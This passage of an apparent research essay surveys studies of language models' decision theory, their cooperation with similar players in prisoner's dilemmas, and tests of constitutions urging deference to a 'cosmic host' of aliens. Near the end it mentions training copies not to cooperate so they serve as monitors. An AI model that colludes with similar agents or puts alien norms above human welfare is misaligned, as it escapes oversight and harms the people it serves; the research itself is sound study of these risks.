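Oesterheld and several co-authors published a set of Newcomb-like questions in 2024, after a smaller set from 2022 had become too easy for models. Some questions test ability, for instance by asking what CDT would recommend in a given case. Others test attitudes by asking what the model would do where CDT and EDT disagree. According to Anthropic's summary, models that did better on the ability questions also tended to favour EDT on the attitude questions. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues,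 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same trend in its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7.

The trend could mean that better reasoning leads to EDT, or that larger models have absorbed more of the online writing that favours it. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

A single score on a scale from CDT to EDT can also mislead. Emery Cooper reviewed the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT and found sixteen where other considerations could confound the attitude labels. One is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her new agent will learn to behave more like CDT than EDT. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but someone who favours EDT could easily agree that no warning is necessary.

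That left 17 questions. Cooper thinks EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all give the same answer to 13 of them, so a preference for FDT cannot explain why the model departed from EDT there. In one of these, which resembled the smoking lesion, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining, although FDT recommends smoking, as does EDT with the tickle defence. Only two of the 17 distinguished ordinary EDT from updateless EDT and FDT. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would keep a bargain after learning that it had won the draw, which is where EDT and UDT disagree about aliens.

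#### Games with a similar player

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and collected ten answers at each step. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

| Model | Response to rising similarity |
|---|---|
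| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%, always cooperate at 100%, with full cooperation starting between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most often, 70% of the time, at 80% similarity, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every level |
| GPT-4o | Mixes the two acts at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

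Six of the nine models therefore responded roughly as an evidential agent would. GPT-5.4 mini often reasoned like a causal decision theorist, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker even at 100 per cent similarity. Several were small or fast versions, so they may be a poor guide to what the strongest systems would do.

Kundu and colleagues also used another model to look for 17 kinds of justification in the written reasoning. Appeals to the player's own payoff were common throughout, while appeals to everyone's welfare were mostly absent. Arguments like Hofstadter's superrationality became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of the reasoning. The models apparently cooperated to do better for themselves, which is also the motive ECL relies on.

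Kundu and colleagues define a similarity equilibrium to describe this behaviour. They assume that when one player changes strategy, the other makes the same change with probability b and otherwise keeps the original strategy. Everyone playing the same strategy is an equilibrium if, given this assumption, no player expects to gain by changing. The definition gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0 and the best outcome in which everyone acts alike when b is 1.

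In our two-civilisation example, each side gets 2 if both commit. A side that switches to refusing gets 0 if the other switches too and 3 if it does not, so its expected payoff is 3(1 − b). Committing is therefore an equilibrium when b is at least one third, the same threshold as under EDT. If both refuse, switching to committing is worth 2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1, so refusing is no longer an equilibrium when b is above one third.

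The models did not all interpret a similarity score this way. Most often they took it as the probability that the other player makes the same choice, and assumed that the other player otherwise defects. On that reading, the similarity above which committing is better in our example is still one third. But a few models took the remaining probability as the chance that the other player does the opposite. At similarity X, refusing is then worth 3(1 − X) and committing is worth 3X − 1, so committing is better only above two thirds. At 50 per cent similarity, committing is therefore better on the first reading and worse on the second.

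An AI would have no similarity score for distant aliens, and the experiments suggest that the models are not very discriminating about what similarity means. Cooperation hardly depended on whether the score came from moral dilemmas, scientific questions or personality tests, and Gemini and Claude even responded to scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable. When the models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it as high. An AI with these habits might commit to helping aliens on very weak evidence of correlation.

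Other results are less worrying. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation tracked whether models expected the other player to reason as they did, not whether it was the same model. Civilisations with separate origins could be similar in that way. In Kundu and colleagues' own tests, more reasoning effort brought behaviour closer to their formal account. But cooperation became much harder in games with more than two players, and ECL would involve a vast number.

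#### The cosmic host

One set of tests is directly about deference to aliens. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for powerful civilisations or other beings whose preferences might set norms for the cosmos. Some of these norms could arise without contact between the host's members, if they predict one another or make correlated choices. Bostrom argues that we should approach these norms with humility, and that an advanced AI might be better than we are at discovering and following them.

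*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* describes 2026 tests of whether written instructions can make models favour the cosmic host. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The author began with a 37-clause document modelled on the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2022 and 2023. Six simulated delegates proposed amendments to every clause, which were then combined into a new constitution. According to the project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the delegates included a Kantian, a consequentialist and one who spoke for acausal coordination. The final texts expressed either 10 or 90 per cent confidence in the cosmic host and drew heavily on ECL.

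Models then read a constitution and responded to 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and myth. In each, they chose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the cosmic host. Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro put the cosmic host first in 18 per cent of its answers, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for the Claude Opus models and 0 to 11 per cent for the GPT models. The Claude models leaned towards human welfare and the GPT models towards reducing suffering.

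The same author gave the 2024 Newcomb-like questions to models with and without the 90 per cent constitution. The table shows the changes the constitution produced, in percentage points.

| Model | Answers favouring the cosmic host | Answers favouring EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 | +29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +4 | +12 |
| GPT-5.1 | fell | +6 |

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 moved towards EDT without becoming much more willing to follow the cosmic host, so accepting evidential reasoning does not automatically lead a model to defer to aliens. Each scenario accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so Opus 4.5's change of 4 points is little more than one scenario.

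Another constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only general ideas about choosing policies, honouring commitments and acting on rules that others could share. It moved Gemini 3 Pro further towards the cosmic host, by 25 points instead of 17, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 26 points instead of 12. The models may therefore respond to the decision theory itself as well as to talk of aliens. But the shorter text also left out a strong instruction to prevent suffering, which may explain some of the difference.

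In one scenario, following the cosmic host meant keeping a machine running while trillions of simulated minds suffered. Several models chose this option without a constitution but rejected it when given the 90 per cent version, because that version prioritised preventing severe suffering. One version of Qwen3 used the logic of ECL to argue against the option, saying that if similar agents everywhere tolerated such suffering, they would destroy the basis for cooperation.

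The tests have serious limits. The author ran most of them only three times, and language models wrote the scenarios and much of the constitutions. The model was given the instructions only as text, and training a model on them might have quite different effects. In two panel discussions, Gemini 3 Pro misread the 10 per cent constitution as expressing 90 per cent confidence, and in one of them it claimed the other models had invented the correct text. The author could not reproduce this later, but a system that can make such a mistake should not make irreversible commitments about aliens.

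### What training is likely to favour

In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good results, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Anthropic cites a 2026 argument by Mallen that such training may favour CDT, because many of these algorithms select actions that cause the model to receive more reward.

A developer could train a model by having two instances of it play our two-civilisation game, each choosing independently. Refusing earns an instance 1 more than committing whatever the other does, so training would reinforce refusal until both refuse and earn nothing. If the developer instead made both instances act alike, committing would earn each of them 2 and refusing 0, so training would reinforce commitment. Rewarding each instance for the pair's combined score would also favour commitment, since each commitment takes 1 from the instance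 that makes it and gives the other 3.

Pressure towards CDT need not produce a CDT agent. Nguyen suggests that evolution should also favour CDT in the long run, yet many humans choose only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Before any reinforcement learning begins, language models also learn from a great deal of human writing, including arguments for EDT. More capable models have tended to express views closer to EDT, so reinforcement learning has not so far made them all express causal views. But when its reward is at stake, a model might not act on the views it expresses.

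Training cannot reward a model according to how distant aliens respond to its choices, because nobody will ever observe the response. How an AI treats aliens will therefore depend on how it generalizes from what it has learned on Earth. A developer that trains copies of a model not to cooperate with one another, to make them better monitors, may also make the model's successors less willing to cooperate with distant aliens.
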